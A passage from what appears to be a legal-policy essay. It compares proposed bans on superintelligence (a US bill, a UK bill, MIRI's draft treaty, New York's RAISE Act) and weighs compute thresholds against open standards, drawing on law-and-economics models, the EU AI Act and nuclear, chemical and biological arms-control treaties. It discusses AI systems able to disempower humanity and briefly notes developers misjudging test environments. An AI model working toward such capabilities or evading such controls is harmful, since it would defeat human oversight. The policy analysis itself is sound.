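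Miotti's reasoning supports a prohibition more strongly than it supports ordinary licensing. A regulator licenses an activity when it knows what safe practice looks like, as it does with aircraft maintenance. If nobody knows how to make a superintelligence safe, an official has no basis for approving one, and any safety plan a company offered would be a guess. This argument depends on Miotti's claim that nobody knows how. Someone who thinks developers will learn to control such systems gradually, by building slightly stronger ones, would prefer to give the regulator discretion. Miotti's own plan uses licences for weaker systems, where he thinks officials can make a sensible judgement.

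### A presumption in MIRI's draft agreement

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's draft agreement of November 2025 relies almost entirely on measures of computation. It would forbid any training run above 10²⁴ operations, one-tenth of the American figure, and allow runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ only under monitoring. Governments would also have to move any group of chips more powerful than 16 H100s, a type of Nvidia processor common in AI data centres, into facilities that inspectors could monitor.

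The limits on chips and on training support each other. If each H100 manages 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second, 16 of them would need about five years to reach 10²⁴ operations. A rogue group that stayed below the chip limit would therefore train a forbidden model very slowly. But it could pass 10²² operations in about 18 days, so inspectors might miss some of the smaller runs that the agreement is meant to monitor.

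The draft still defines superintelligence by outcome, as AI with enough superhuman ability to plan and carry out the destruction of humanity. This resembles the second half of the American definition. The draft then presumes that anyone who exceeds the training limits without authorisation is trying to create superintelligence, so inspectors who found a secret run of 2 × 10²⁴ operations would not have to prove what its owners intended.

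A treaty can include such a presumption because it governs relations between states, but an American criminal statute could not safely copy it. In *Sandstrom v. Montana* (1979), the Supreme Court overturned a murder conviction because the judge had told the jury that the law presumes people intend the ordinary consequences of their acts. The jury might have thought this relieved the prosecution of its duty to prove intent. Congress can avoid this problem by making the unauthorised training run an offence in itself, as the pause does.

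MIRI's draft also restricts research that would advance AI towards superintelligence or make violations harder to detect, because better methods could let people build dangerous systems with less computation. This restriction has to be more open-ended than the numerical limits, since it covers discoveries that nobody has made yet. An international technical body would interpret and update the rules. The numerical limits depend on the research restriction to remain effective, although it is much harder to measure.

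### What New York kept

New York's legislature passed a milder combination, the RAISE Act, in June 2025. As passed, the bill barred large developers from deploying a frontier model if doing so would create an unreasonable risk of critical harm. It defined critical harm as at least 100 deaths or serious injuries, or at least $1 billion in damage, caused in one of two ways. Either someone used the model to create or use a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, or the model acted with no meaningful human involvement in a way that would be a sufficiently serious crime if a person did it.

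The proposal used numerical thresholds to determine who had to comply. Its main definition of a frontier model required more than 10²⁶ operations and more than $100 million in computing costs. The state's attorney general could have sought penalties of up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones. Violations would not have carried prison sentences. The attorney general would have had to prove that the risk was unreasonable, but not that there was intent.

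Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act in December 2025 after agreeing on changes with legislators, who passed them in 2026. The final law drops the ban on deployment. It keeps a compute threshold of 10²⁶ operations and requires large developers to publish their safety frameworks and report serious incidents, generally within 72 hours. The maximum penalties fell to $1 million and $3 million. The law takes effect on 1 January 2027.

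Hernandez warned that policymakers would settle for whatever was easiest to measure. What happened in New York partly confirms her warning, since the state's leaders removed the clause about harm and kept the numerical threshold. But the threshold, which once set the limits of a prohibition, now identifies the companies that must publish documents and report accidents, and a rough measure is good enough for that.

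### The proposals compared

| Proposal | Outcome clause | Measurable trigger | Mental element | Enforcer | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act (US) | No system that exceeds humans in most domains or could destroy or disempower humanity; no system with a precursor characteristic | 10²⁵ operations, for the pause and later approvals | Recklessness, for prison | New Department of Artificial Intelligence, with federal prosecutors | Up to 20 years in prison, a ten-year industry ban, forfeiture, dissolution |
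| Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill (UK) | No system able to do serious damage to national security by defeating human authorities | None | Intent or reckless disregard, for the development offence | Prosecutors and criminal courts | Criminal penalties |
| MIRI's draft agreement | No AI able to plan and carry out the destruction of humanity | 10²⁴ operations for the ban, 10²² for monitoring, 16 H100s for registered chips | The agreement presumes the aim from a breach of the limits | Member states and an international technical body | National penalties; pressure on states, and as a last resort action against facilities |
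| RAISE Act, 2025 text | No deployment that creates an unreasonable risk of critical harm | 10²⁶ operations and $100 million in computing costs | None; the test is unreasonable risk | New York attorney general | Up to $10 million, then $30 million |
| RAISE Act, final law | None | 10²⁶ operations | None for most duties | Attorney general, with a new state office | Up to $1 million, then $3 million |

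None of these proposals would currently support a prosecution for building superintelligence, because the only one that has become law no longer contains a ban. Suppose the American bill were in force and a company had just finished a training run of 4 × 10²⁵ operations without permission, using 10,000 chips for about 116 days. The company says the model is an ordinary programming assistant.

The prosecutor would charge the company with breaking the pause, or with training without authorisation if the pause had ended. The evidence would be chip invoices, electricity bills, training logs, and a manager's email mentioning the limit. The prosecutor would not need an expert to explain what superintelligence is, and the company could lose even if it proved that its assistant was harmless.

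Charges under the precursor clause would require testing the model and arguing what the results meant. Charges under the definition of superintelligence would also require a list of human domains. A sensible prosecutor would leave both out of the first case, or add them only if the model had done something extraordinary.

The outcome clauses would matter when a developer stayed under the threshold. If a small team used a new method to build a powerful hacking system with 10²⁴ operations, neither the pause nor any approval requirement tied to the same threshold would apply. The prosecutor would have to rely on the precursor clause, and would probably start with hacking, because an expert could show the jury the system breaking into a test computer.

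## When an open standard works better than a precise rule

A compute limit is easier to enforce in court than a precursor clause, but legislators have to choose a number in advance and choose again when the technology changes. Whether this is worthwhile depends on how often anyone will use the number and how long it stays accurate.

### Drafting costs and the number of cases

Louis Kaplow gives the standard economic account of this choice in *Rules Versus Standards* (1992). He argues that rules usually cost more to create, because someone has to work out their content beforehand. Standards are cheaper to create but more expensive to use, because companies pay more to find out what a standard requires and courts pay more to apply it.

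Leave the companies aside for a moment. Let R be the cost of drafting the rule and r the cost of applying it to one case, and let S and s be the same costs for the standard. After n cases the rule has cost R + n × r and the standard has cost S + n × s. The rule is therefore cheaper when

n > (R − S) / (s − r)

In a hypothetical example, a precise rule costs $50 million to draft, mostly for research into where the line should go, and an open standard costs $5 million. Each case then costs $100,000 under the rule and $3 million under the standard, because the standard requires expert witnesses and a long trial. The rule costs $45 million more to draft but saves $2.9 million per case, so the standard is cheaper overall if there are 15 or fewer cases.

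| Number of cases | Total cost of the rule | Total cost of the standard |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | $50.1 million | $8 million |
| 15 | $51.5 million | $50 million |
| 16 | $51.6 million | $53 million |
| 100 | $60 million | $305 million |

Speed limits are numbers because police apply them to millions of drivers, so the cost of surveying a road and choosing a limit is tiny per driver. Few surgeons attempt the same unusual operation, so writing a detailed code for it would be wasteful, and courts instead ask whether the surgeon took reasonable care.

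Kaplow also separates the question of when a law's content is decided from how detailed the law is. A single compute limit is a simple rule, while a schedule with different limits for weather models, chatbots and protein models would be a complicated one. The schedule would match the danger more closely but take more work to write and read.

### A ban that binds a dozen developers

Perhaps a dozen companies could come close to building superintelligence in the next few years. If prosecutors brought one case every two years, they would need 32 years to reach 16 cases. If court costs were the only consideration, an open standard would clearly be better than a precise rule.

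But companies consult lawyers far more often than they go to court. Suppose 12 developers each plan one large training run a year, and legal advice on each run costs $2 million under the standard and $0.2 million under the rule. The rule then saves the industry $21.6 million a year and recovers its extra drafting cost in about 25 months, even if nobody is ever prosecuted.

That calculation holds only if the rule stays useful for 25 months. If officials had to spend $20 million a year revising it, the yearly saving would fall to $1.6 million and the rule would take 28 years to pay for itself. Having few developers to regulate is therefore only a weak reason to choose the standard, and how quickly the rule goes out of date matters more.

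All these sums are small compared with the harm the ban is meant to prevent and with what the companies spend on chips. If a legislature believed a $50 million study would put the line in the right place, it should pay for the study. The stronger reason to prefer a standard is that no study can yet show where the line belongs, and a standard lets officials use what they learn later.

Kaplow also argues that people follow rules more closely than standards when they can find out more cheaply what the rules require. This matters a great deal for a small shop but less for a frontier developer, which can afford expert legal advice. However, a developer can't learn what its next model will be able to do from a lawyer or from the exact wording of a rule.

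A court's ruling after the event could come too late for a ban on superintelligence. But because there are few developers, a licensing department could examine a dozen projects a year and decide whether each one is acceptable before training begins. This kind of advance review would be impossible for driving in fog because there are too many drivers.

### How companies respond to an uncertain line

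*Incentives to Comply with Uncertain Legal Standards* (Calfee and Craswell, 1985) showed that a vague law can deter either too little or too much. One of its examples is a railway whose engines throw sparks that may set fire to neighbouring fields. The company can reduce the risk by running fewer trains or fitting better spark arresters, but it does not know how much care a court will demand.

In their model, x is the amount of risk the company creates, B(x) is its benefit from taking that risk, and L(x) is the expected harm to others. F(x) is the probability that a court will find the company liable. If a liable company has to pay for all the harm, its expected gain is

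B(x) − F(x) × L(x)

Being more careful saves the company money in two ways. It reduces the harm the company may have to pay for and the probability that it will have to pay at all. The first saving is too small an incentive on its own, because a company that may escape liability does not count all the harm it causes. The second is a private benefit that can lead the company to take more care than is worthwhile for society.

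Suppose the railway has already found the best balance, where one more precaution would cost $10 million and prevent $10 million of expected fire damage. Even with that precaution, fires would still cause $100 million of expected damage. Without it, the company has a 50% chance of being liable. If the precaution also lowers that chance by 10 percentage points, it saves the company about $5 million through fewer fires and $10 million through the lower chance of liability. The company will spend $10 million to save $15 million, although society gains nothing overall.

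If judges disagree so widely that the same precaution lowers the chance of liability by only 2 points, it saves $5 million plus $2 million, which is less than it costs. The company will not buy it and will probably cut back on the care it already takes.

*Probabilistic Compliance* (Raskolnikov 2017) reproduces one of the pair's later simulations and adds the chance that the company's choice turns out to be lawful. The best level of risk is 500, and higher numbers mean more dangerous conduct. The standard deviation measures how widely the limits a court might choose are spread around 500.

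| Standard deviation | Level of risk the company chooses | Chance that the choice is lawful |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 497 | 100% |
| 100 | 407 | 82% |
| 400 | 500 | 50% |
| 1,000 | 626 | 45% |

The company is too careful when it is moderately uncertain about the law and too bold when it is extremely uncertain. With a standard deviation of 400, it happens to choose the ideal level, but a court has an even chance of finding it in breach. Raskolnikov concludes that greater certainty generally leads companies to take positions that are more likely to be lawful, even where it moves their conduct away from the social ideal. A regulator who wants safe conduct and a prosecutor who wants few doubtful cases could therefore disagree about how clear the law should be.

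The result also depends on what a guilty company pays. *Legal Error* (Schwartz, 1998) describes a reply by the legal scholars Marcel Kahan and Mark Grady, who assume that a company pays only for harm that the required care would have prevented. On that assumption, uncertainty never makes anyone too careful. Kahan illustrates the assumption with a cricket ground whose fence is too low. The owner is not liable for a ball that would have cleared even a fence of the required height.

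The American bill is closer to Calfee and Craswell's assumption, because a developer slightly over the line could face dissolution, the same penalty as one far beyond it. Their model would predict that developers keep a wide safety margin. They also show that risk-averse companies would be even more cautious.

In a different model, which Schwartz also describes, a company can only obey the law or break it. If a court would wrongly convict 30% of companies that obeyed and convict 70% of those that did not, breaking the law raises the chance of conviction by only 40 percentage points. With a penalty of $1 billion, a company that expects to gain more than $400 million from a breach will break the law. This model suits the decision whether to pursue superintelligence at all, while Calfee and Craswell's suits a developer deciding how close to the legal limit to go.

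Selective enforcement complicates the prediction further. *Harmful, Harmless, and Beneficial Uncertainty in Law* (CLS Blue Sky Blog, 2017) points out that regulators with few resources may pursue the worst violations because those are easier to prove. A developer that expected officials to ignore borderline cases would leave a smaller margin. Schwartz warns that there is almost no evidence on how often courts misjudge the required level of care or how companies respond, so all these models describe possible effects without establishing how common they are.

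### When excess caution is worth having

When a ban is meant to prevent a catastrophe, the legislature may want developers to be excessively cautious, though economists in this tradition usually count excess caution as waste. A developer that stops well short of superintelligence because it fears a broad reading of the law also leaves a margin for error in its own tests.

Suppose an uncertain ban makes developers abandon ten harmless projects worth $2 billion each, and that a catastrophe would cost $100 trillion, somewhat less than the world produces in a year. The developers' caution costs $20 billion, so it is worthwhile if it lowers the probability of catastrophe by more than 0.02 percentage points. If the whole risk is 0.01%, as Dean Ball estimates, the caution would not be worthwhile even if it removed the risk entirely, but it would be well worth $20 billion if the risk is over 90%,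 as Max Tegmark estimates. A catastrophe that killed everyone would cost far more than $100 trillion, so even a very small reduction in that risk would justify losing the projects.

Excess caution can also reduce safety. Developers might abandon research into controlling AI, or repairs to models that people already use. The developers most likely to hold back are those that already take the law seriously, while a company determined to build superintelligence would carry on. Excess caution is most useful near the banned capability, where a mistake might be irreversible, and is mostly wasted on ordinary products. A legislature could encourage caution where it is most useful by applying an open standard to the most powerful systems and clearly exempting weaker ones.

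Companies' doubt about what a standard requires may also fade. Raskolnikov describes how lawyers who advise on a new standard gradually settle on a common interpretation, while their clients press them to approve cheaper and riskier positions. Companies then take less care each year, even though the official wording stays the same. Regulators can counter this by clarifying the law or by repeating that it remains unclear.

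A 2004 US law targeted companies that moved their legal home abroad, often to pay less tax, but spared those with "substantial business activities" in the new country. The Treasury first interpreted that phrase through a list of factors, with examples and a safe harbour, a level of activity that always qualified. It then kept the factors but dropped the examples and safe harbour, and finally required at least 25% of the group's employees, pay, assets and income to be in the new country. AI officials might not have the ten years the Treasury took to arrive at that number, but they could also start with a standard and replace it with a rule as they gained experience.

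### How a list of gun features missed its target

The 1994 assault weapons ban shows the risk of legislators choosing measurable features too early or for the wrong reasons. The ban covered certain named models, plus any semi-automatic rifle that took a detachable magazine and had at least two of five features: a folding or telescoping stock, a protruding pistol grip, a bayonet mount, a grenade launcher, and a flash suppressor or a barrel threaded to take one.

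Anyone, including the manufacturers, could apply this test by looking at the gun. The manufacturers kept the pistol grip, removed the bayonet mount and flash suppressor, and went on selling rifles that fired the same ammunition at the same rate. The new rifles were lawful because they had only one feature from the list.

Christopher Koper, a criminologist who evaluated the federal assault weapons ban for the Justice Department in 2004, found that the share of gun crimes involving these weapons had fallen by 17% to 72% in the places he studied. But criminals had used them in only about 2% to 8% of gun crimes before the ban, and the use of other guns with large magazines offset at least part of the fall. Koper expected any effect of renewing the ban to be small, perhaps too small to measure. Congress let it expire that September.

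The ban had another weakness besides its list of features. It exempted the millions of guns and large magazines that people already owned, so even a better definition would have taken years to have much effect. The ten-round limit on magazines made more sense than the list, since it affects how many shots someone can fire before reloading.

An older law on imported guns uses an open standard. Since 1968 it has generally allowed importers to bring in only guns suitable for "sporting purposes". In 1989 federal officials used that phrase to stop imports of 43 models of semi-automatic rifle. Foreign makers removed the military features and started selling again. In 1998 officials decided that the modified rifles were unsuitable for sport because they could take large military magazines, and stopped imports of more than 50 models without new legislation.

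The import standard let officials respond to a redesign that the domestic list allowed. It also gave them wide discretion, since the agency could use any definition of "sporting" that a court would accept. Officials still took nine years to respond, and an AI department would have to be much faster.

### How a compute threshold ages

A compute threshold is a better proxy than a bayonet mount, because more computation generally produces a more capable model. But the relationship changes as researchers find better training methods. If efficiency triples every year, a model that takes 10²⁵ operations to train today could be matched in two years with a ninth as many, or about 1.1 × 10²⁴. The 10,000 chips that needed 29 days for the original run would then need just over three days.

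One estimate comes from *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* (2024), by Anson Ho and colleagues. For models released between 2012 and 2023, the computation needed to reach a given performance halved about every eight months, with a plausible range of 5 to 14 months. This means it fell by a factor of about 2.8 each year, with a range of 1.8 to 5.3.

| Time for the required computation to halve | Operations needed after two years to match 10²⁵ today |
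|---|---|
| 14 months | 3.0 × 10²⁴ |
| 8 months | 1.25 × 10²⁴ |
| 5 months | 3.6 × 10²³ |

Dario Amodei guessed in January 2025 that the current rate was about fourfold a year. Later that year, Ho and others used a wider set of benchmarks and found rates somewhat higher than the 2024 study's but broadly consistent with them. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach and others, 2025) found that much of the gain came from methods that help large models far more than small ones. If this is right, a single yearly rate is misleading, and a small team working well below the threshold may benefit less than these calculations suggest.

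A fixed threshold therefore becomes both too weak and too strict over time. It becomes too strict because, as chips get cheaper, more companies can afford 10²⁵ operations for ordinary products, and the law covers all of these companies.

Officials can update the number, as the American bill would require every year. The EU's AI Act requires the European Commission to amend its 10²⁵ threshold when necessary, citing better algorithms and hardware as reasons. At a threefold annual gain, the limit would have to fall to about 1.2 × 10²³ after four years to stay at the same level of capability. A run of that size takes about 86,000 chip-hours, which costs roughly $170,000 at an assumed $2 an hour.

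Many universities and small companies could afford that. The department would then deal with hundreds of developers instead of a dozen. This strengthens Kaplow's argument for a rule, because the department would have to keep the cost of each case low. But more of the projects would be harmless. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's lower limit of 10²⁴ only delays this problem. At the same rate of progress, in about 25 months developers could match today's 10²⁵ models while staying under that limit.

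### Article 5 of the EU AI Act

Europe already has open standards for AI in force. Article 5 of the AI Act has prohibited eight practices since 2 February 2025, and some prohibitions depend on harm. One covers systems that distort people's decisions through subliminal, manipulative or deceptive techniques in a way that causes, or is reasonably likely to cause, "significant harm". It applies whether the distortion is the system's objective or its effect. A similar clause protects people who are vulnerable because of their age, disability or social or economic situation.

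The Act sets no threshold for significant harm. The European Commission published about 140 pages of guidelines two days after the prohibitions took effect. They tell authorities to consider how severe the harm is, how many people it affects, how vulnerable they are, and whether it is lasting or reversible. In one example, a therapeutic chatbot uses subliminal techniques to help people stop smoking. Users may feel some discomfort, but the Commission does not regard this as significant harm.

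The guidelines do not bind the courts, and the EU's Court of Justice has final authority over how the Act is interpreted. But the guidelines give companies some of the benefit of a rule without requiring legislators to reopen the Act each time a new product appears. By Kaplow's reasoning, they were worth the effort of writing because Article 5 applies to a huge number of businesses. Some of the article's other prohibitions are much closer to rules, such as the one that bars employers from using AI to infer their workers' emotions except for medical or safety reasons.

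Experience with a standard can also show legislators which rules to write. In September 2024 the Dutch data protection authority fined Clearview AI, a facial-recognition company, €30.5 million under the GDPR for building a database from online photographs of people's faces. The GDPR has no specific rule on such databases. Article 5 of the AI Act now expressly forbids AI systems that create or expand them by untargeted scraping.

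An open standard still covers only the kinds of harm its drafters had in mind. Early in 2026, users of xAI's chatbot Grok produced sexualised images of real people without their consent. The "significant harm" clauses did not clearly apply, because they concern people whose decisions a system distorts, and nobody had manipulated the women in the pictures. The Commission opened an investigation under a different law, the Digital Services Act.

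Legislators then amended Article 5. *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (National Law Review, 2026) reports that the changes took effect on 27 July, and that new bans on AI-generated intimate imagery and child sexual abuse material apply from 2 December 2026. These bans are defined by outcome, since they apply whatever type of model made the picture. They are much easier to apply than a ban on superintelligence, because an investigator can look at the picture.

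A company that violates Article 5 can be fined up to €35 million or 7% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. Authorities have been able to impose these fines since 2 August 2025, but none appears to have been made public so far. By comparison, the French regulator fined Google €50 million eight months after the GDPR took effect.

The lack of fines is hard to interpret. Companies may have withdrawn doubtful products, as Calfee and Craswell's model would predict. But many EU countries also missed the deadline for appointing the authorities that enforce the Act, and manipulation is difficult to prove. Article 5 shows that a legislature can pass open prohibitions and that officials can explain them in useful detail, but there is not yet evidence from it that anyone can enforce them against a company that contests enforcement.

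### Starting with principles and adding rules

Europe's progression from broad wording to guidelines resembles a 2024 proposal for regulating frontier AI. *From Principles to Rules*, by Jonas Schuett, Markus Anderljung and colleagues, recommended that governments begin by requiring developers to follow broad principles, such as making their systems safe and secure. Regulators would closely supervise how each developer did this, quickly build expertise, and write more specific rules as they learned which safety measures worked.

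They favored principles over detailed rules because they thought the risks were changing and poorly understood, many safety practices were new, and developers were in the best position to improve them. They accepted that principles are harder to enforce and give companies less certainty. But they feared that detailed rules would soon be out of date and would encourage companies to follow them mechanically.

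The last of their reasons looks weaker after the break-ins of 2026, when both OpenAI and Anthropic misjudged their test environments. A developer may know more about its model than anyone else and still not supervise it well. The plan was also about making permitted development safe, whereas a ban requires deciding which development must stop. A principle such as "do not build superintelligence" would leave that decision to the companies unless a regulator could overrule them before training began.

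The American bill would work in the opposite order, starting with an exact number and moving to case-by-case approval later. An exact number is tolerable for a short pause, because if efficiency triples in a year, officials can lower the limit to match. But if the department took four years to open, developers could by then match today's 10²⁵-operation models with about one-eightieth of the computation, and the threshold could miss them unless someone had kept it up to date.

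## What weapons treaties show about precise and open-ended bans

In *The Problem with Defining an “AGI Ban” by Outcome (a lawyer’s take)*, Hernandez bases her demand for exact thresholds partly on nuclear arms control. She argues that nuclear treaties succeeded because they banned things officials could measure: tests with any nuclear yield, 8 kg of plutonium, 25 kg of highly enriched uranium, and missiles able to carry 500 kg over 300 km. The weights and distances are real figures, but no treaty uses them as the limit of a ban, and the test ban treaty does not contain the words "zero yield".

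### Where the nuclear figures come from

The 8 kg and 25 kg figures come from the safeguards glossary of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects civil nuclear material worldwide. The IAEA calls each a "significant quantity", roughly the amount that might be enough to make a nuclear explosive after manufacturing losses. The uranium figure counts only uranium-235, the isotope that sustains a chain reaction, so one significant quantity of uranium enriched to 60% weighs about 42 kg.

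Inspectors use these quantities to plan their work, aiming to visit each site often enough and measure carefully enough to notice if somebody removes a significant quantity. They also consider the form of the material. The IAEA estimates that a country with the right equipment could turn plutonium metal into bomb components in 7 to 10 days, but would need one to three months if the plutonium were still inside used reactor fuel.

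Neither weight is a legal limit. Japan lawfully keeps more than eight tonnes of plutonium on its territory under inspection, which is over 1,000 significant quantities. A country that took 2 kg from a civilian plant to make a weapon would break its safeguards agreement, even though 2 kg is a quarter of a significant quantity. The IAEA defines diversion by purpose, as removing material from peaceful activities for weapons "or for purposes unknown", so inspectors don't have to prove what a government intended.

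The figures also depend on money and on assumptions about the adversary. Moore (2025), in *The IAEA's "Significant Quantity"*, notes that the US Department of Energy uses 4 kg for plutonium because its assumptions differ. If the IAEA also used 4 kg, it would have to inspect about twice as often, and it is already short of funds.

The missile figure comes from the Missile Technology Control Regime (MTCR), an arrangement among 35 countries to limit exports. The MTCR's official website describes it as an informal political understanding with no binding obligations and no system of verification. Members nearly always refuse to export a missile or drone that can carry 500 kg over 300 km, but they may build as many as they like. In 2003 they supplemented the numerical limits with a test of purpose, agreeing to control unlisted items too if the buyer may intend them for delivering weapons of mass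 destruction.

In the 1987 Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty, the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to eliminate their ground-launched missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 km. They destroyed 2,692 missiles while inspectors watched. Because the limits were exact, inspectors knew which missiles to count. But the inspections ended in 2001, and the United States later accused Russia of testing a missile beyond 500 km. Russia said the missile's range was 480 km, and the treaty ended in 2019.

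### The Non-Proliferation Treaty

The 1968 treaty forbids countries without nuclear weapons to "manufacture or otherwise acquire" them. Its full text, in UNODA's *Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT)*, does not limit the quantity of material or define "manufacture" or "nuclear weapon". FAS's *Fighting Proliferation* adds that there is no agreed definition of a nuclear explosion, so the treaty's phrase "nuclear explosive device" is also unclear.

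Governments judged "manufacture" by an activity's purpose, as the physicist James Acton describes in *What Does Article IV Mean?* (Arms Control Wonk, 2008). William Foster, who led the US arms control agency during the negotiations, told the Senate that facts showing an activity was meant to produce a nuclear explosive would tend to show a breach. Building a prototype or making parts that had no other use would count as manufacture. Enriching uranium or stockpiling fissile material for a peaceful programme would not, as long as inspectors had access.

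Acton thinks nobody can establish peaceful intent in practice. Declassified documents in the National Security Archive's *The Impulse towards a Safer World* (2008) show that, before the Non-Proliferation Treaty was signed, American officials warned that a country could legally reach "nuclear pregnancy", meaning it was close to being able to build a bomb, and then withdraw. The treaty requires only three months' notice of withdrawal. North Korea announced its withdrawal in 2003 and tested a bomb in 2006.

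The treaty makes up for some of this vagueness with a duty that is much easier to check. Countries without nuclear weapons must accept inspection of all the fissionable material in their peaceful activities. In June 2025 the IAEA's governing board found Iran in breach of its safeguards obligations without having to decide whether Iran was building a bomb. The main reason was that Iran had not explained nuclear material at undeclared sites.

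President Kennedy feared in 1963 that 15 to 25 countries might have nuclear weapons by the 1970s. Nine have them today. The Non-Proliferation Treaty helped hold the number down despite its undefined terms, though alliances, costs and export controls did too.

### The test ban and "zero yield"

The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty of 1996 forbids "any nuclear weapon test explosion or any other nuclear explosion" (James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies, *Nuclear Weapon Testing Treaties*, 2026). FAS's *Article I*, the US government's analysis of the clause, explains that the American negotiators left "explosion" undefined because they thought a technical definition was unnecessary and probably problematic.

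"Zero yield" is the common name for what the negotiators meant. UNIDIR's *Unfinished Business* records that some nuclear powers had wanted to keep the right to conduct very small tests before the United States and France committed to a zero-yield ban in 1995. A zero-yield ban still allows some release of nuclear energy, as in reactors and some permitted weapons experiments. The United States considers a test banned if it produces a supercritical chain reaction, one that grows by itself. Evans, in *Remedying the Limitations of the CTBT?*, points out that the treaty does not cover subcritical tests, in which the reaction dies out, or computer simulations.

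The negotiators also rejected a ban on preparing for a test. They considered it unnecessary, too difficult to define and too costly to verify, and the United States wanted to be able to resume testing if it left the treaty. A country may therefore dig the tunnel, build the device and install the instruments. This counts against Hernandez's description of nuclear treaties as bans on precursors.

A ban on all nuclear test explosions sets an exact limit of zero, but outsiders cannot measure compliance from a distance. In February 2026 the United States accused China of secretly testing a weapon on 22 June 2020 and muffling the blast by setting it off in a large cavern, a technique called decoupling. Hansler and Atwood (2026), in *US accuses China of secret nuclear test*, quote the head of the test ban organisation, who said its sensors had found nothing consistent with a nuclear test that day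 but can detect only explosions of about 500 tonnes of TNT or more, roughly 3% of the Hiroshima bomb. China says it observes a moratorium on testing.

Christopher Yeaw, an American arms control official, later said that a station in Kazakhstan had recorded a magnitude 2.75 tremor near China's test site that was very unlikely to be anything but an explosion. Satellite images neither proved nor disproved the accusation, according to Vesti.bg's *САЩ разкриват нови подробности за предполагаем таен китайски ядрен тест*. Yeaw argued that the United States would be at an intolerable disadvantage if it observed a strict zero while rivals ran tests too small to detect. *U.S. Mimics "Decoupled" Nuclear Detonation By Blowing Up A Tunnel Conventionally* (Trevithick, 2026) reported that American scientists have since blown up a tunnel with conventional explosives to learn how to recognise muffled tests.

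The treaty allows inspections at the site of a suspected test, but only once it enters into force. Kommersant's *Договор, не испытанный временем* (2026) reports 179 ratifications, but the treaty cannot enter into force until certain named countries, including the United States, China and Russia, have all ratified it.

A higher limit would not have ended such disputes. In 1974 the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to keep underground tests below 150 kilotons. American officials then accused the Soviet Union of exceeding the limit, partly because they had misjudged how well the rock under the Soviet test site carried seismic waves.

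### The general purpose criterion

The Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, has a more carefully designed open-ended ban. Lawyers call its central test the general purpose criterion. Under the definitions published by the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), an official works through three questions.

The official first asks whether the substance is toxic, which means that its chemical action on life processes can cause death, temporary incapacitation or permanent harm to people or animals. Its origin and method of production do not matter. The official then asks whether it is intended for a purpose the Convention permits. These purposes are peaceful uses such as industry, farming and medicine, protection against chemical weapons, military uses that do not rely on toxicity, and law enforcement. Finally, the official checks whether the type and quantity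 fit the purpose. A toxic chemical that fails either of the last two tests is a chemical weapon, even if it is still in a storage tank.

| Hypothetical case | Permitted purpose? | Suitable type and quantity? | Chemical weapon? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A waterworks stores 20 tonnes of chlorine to disinfect drinking water | Yes | Yes | No |
| A militia stores ten cylinders of chlorine to drop on a town | No | Does not matter | Yes |
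| A government laboratory keeps 5 grams of the nerve agent sarin to test gas masks | Yes | Yes | No |
| The same laboratory keeps 500 kg of sarin and gives the same reason | Claimed | No | Yes |

The quantity test partly addresses Acton's doubt about proving intent. If a laboratory holds 500 kg of sarin and says it is for testing gas masks, an inspector can reject that explanation without direct evidence of intent, because such tests don't require that much.

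The Convention also has three lists of chemicals, called schedules. WFUNA's *WIMUNNY26 OPCW Study Guide* (2025) describes Schedule 1 as covering chemicals that have served mainly as weapons and have little or no peaceful use. Schedule 3 includes phosgene, a gas that killed thousands of soldiers in the First World War and that factories now use to make plastics. Governments must declare to the OPCW any plant that makes more than 30 tonnes of it a year. The schedules determine what governments report and where inspectors look, but the ban also covers chemicals that are not listed. Chlorine is not on any schedule, yet OPCW investigators treated the chlorine cylinders that killed 43 people in the Syrian town of Douma in 2018 as chemical weapons.

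### Novichok

Soviet chemists developed the Novichok nerve agents in the 1970s and 1980s. One of the chemists, Vil Mirzayanov, revealed the programme in 1992, but the negotiators left these agents off the schedules. In September 2017 the OPCW confirmed that Russia had destroyed the last of its declared stockpile of almost 40,000 tonnes of chemical weapons.

Less than six months later, somebody put a Novichok agent on the front door of Sergei Skripal, a former Russian intelligence officer who had spied for Britain and was living in Salisbury. He and his daughter survived. Dawn Sturgess, a local woman, died that July after spraying herself from a discarded perfume bottle that contained the poison. Britain blamed the Russian state, which denied involvement.

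The Novichok agent used in Salisbury in March 2018 already counted as a chemical weapon under the general purpose criterion, so Britain could accuse Russia of breaking the Convention without first changing the schedules. The OPCW's laboratories confirmed which chemical the attackers had used. But because the schedules did not yet list Novichok agents, Russia had no specific duty to declare them, and inspectors checking declared stocks were unlikely to find a few undeclared grams.

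Member states added families of Novichok agents to Schedule 1 of the Chemical Weapons Convention in November 2019, the first time they had changed the schedules. The additions took effect in June 2020. That August, the Russian opposition politician Alexei Navalny fell ill on a flight from Siberia. The OPCW found a nerve agent in his samples that was similar to the newly listed ones but not on the list. A ban on listed chemicals alone would not have covered this poisoning or the 2018 Novichok poisoning in Salisbury. The convention's open-ended ban covered both but did not prevent them.

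### The Soviet biological weapons programme

The Biological Weapons Convention, which opened for signature in 1972 and took effect in 1975, also defines its ban by purpose. Countries may not develop, produce or keep germs or toxins "of types and in quantities" that have no justification for protective or other peaceful purposes. But the convention has no inspectorate. A country that suspects a violation can complain to the UN Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto.

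The Soviet Union signed the Convention and then secretly expanded its germ weapons programme. Much of the work took place in Biopreparat, a network of institutes that claimed to make vaccines and medicines. The programme employed tens of thousands of people, who worked on diseases including anthrax, plague and smallpox.

In April 1979 anthrax spores escaped from a military laboratory in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat, and some Western scientists found this plausible. Vladimir Pasechnik, who directed one of the programme's institutes, defected to Britain in 1989 and described the programme. President Yeltsin admitted in 1992 that it had existed. An American-led team later showed that most of the Sverdlovsk victims had been downwind of the laboratory on a single day.

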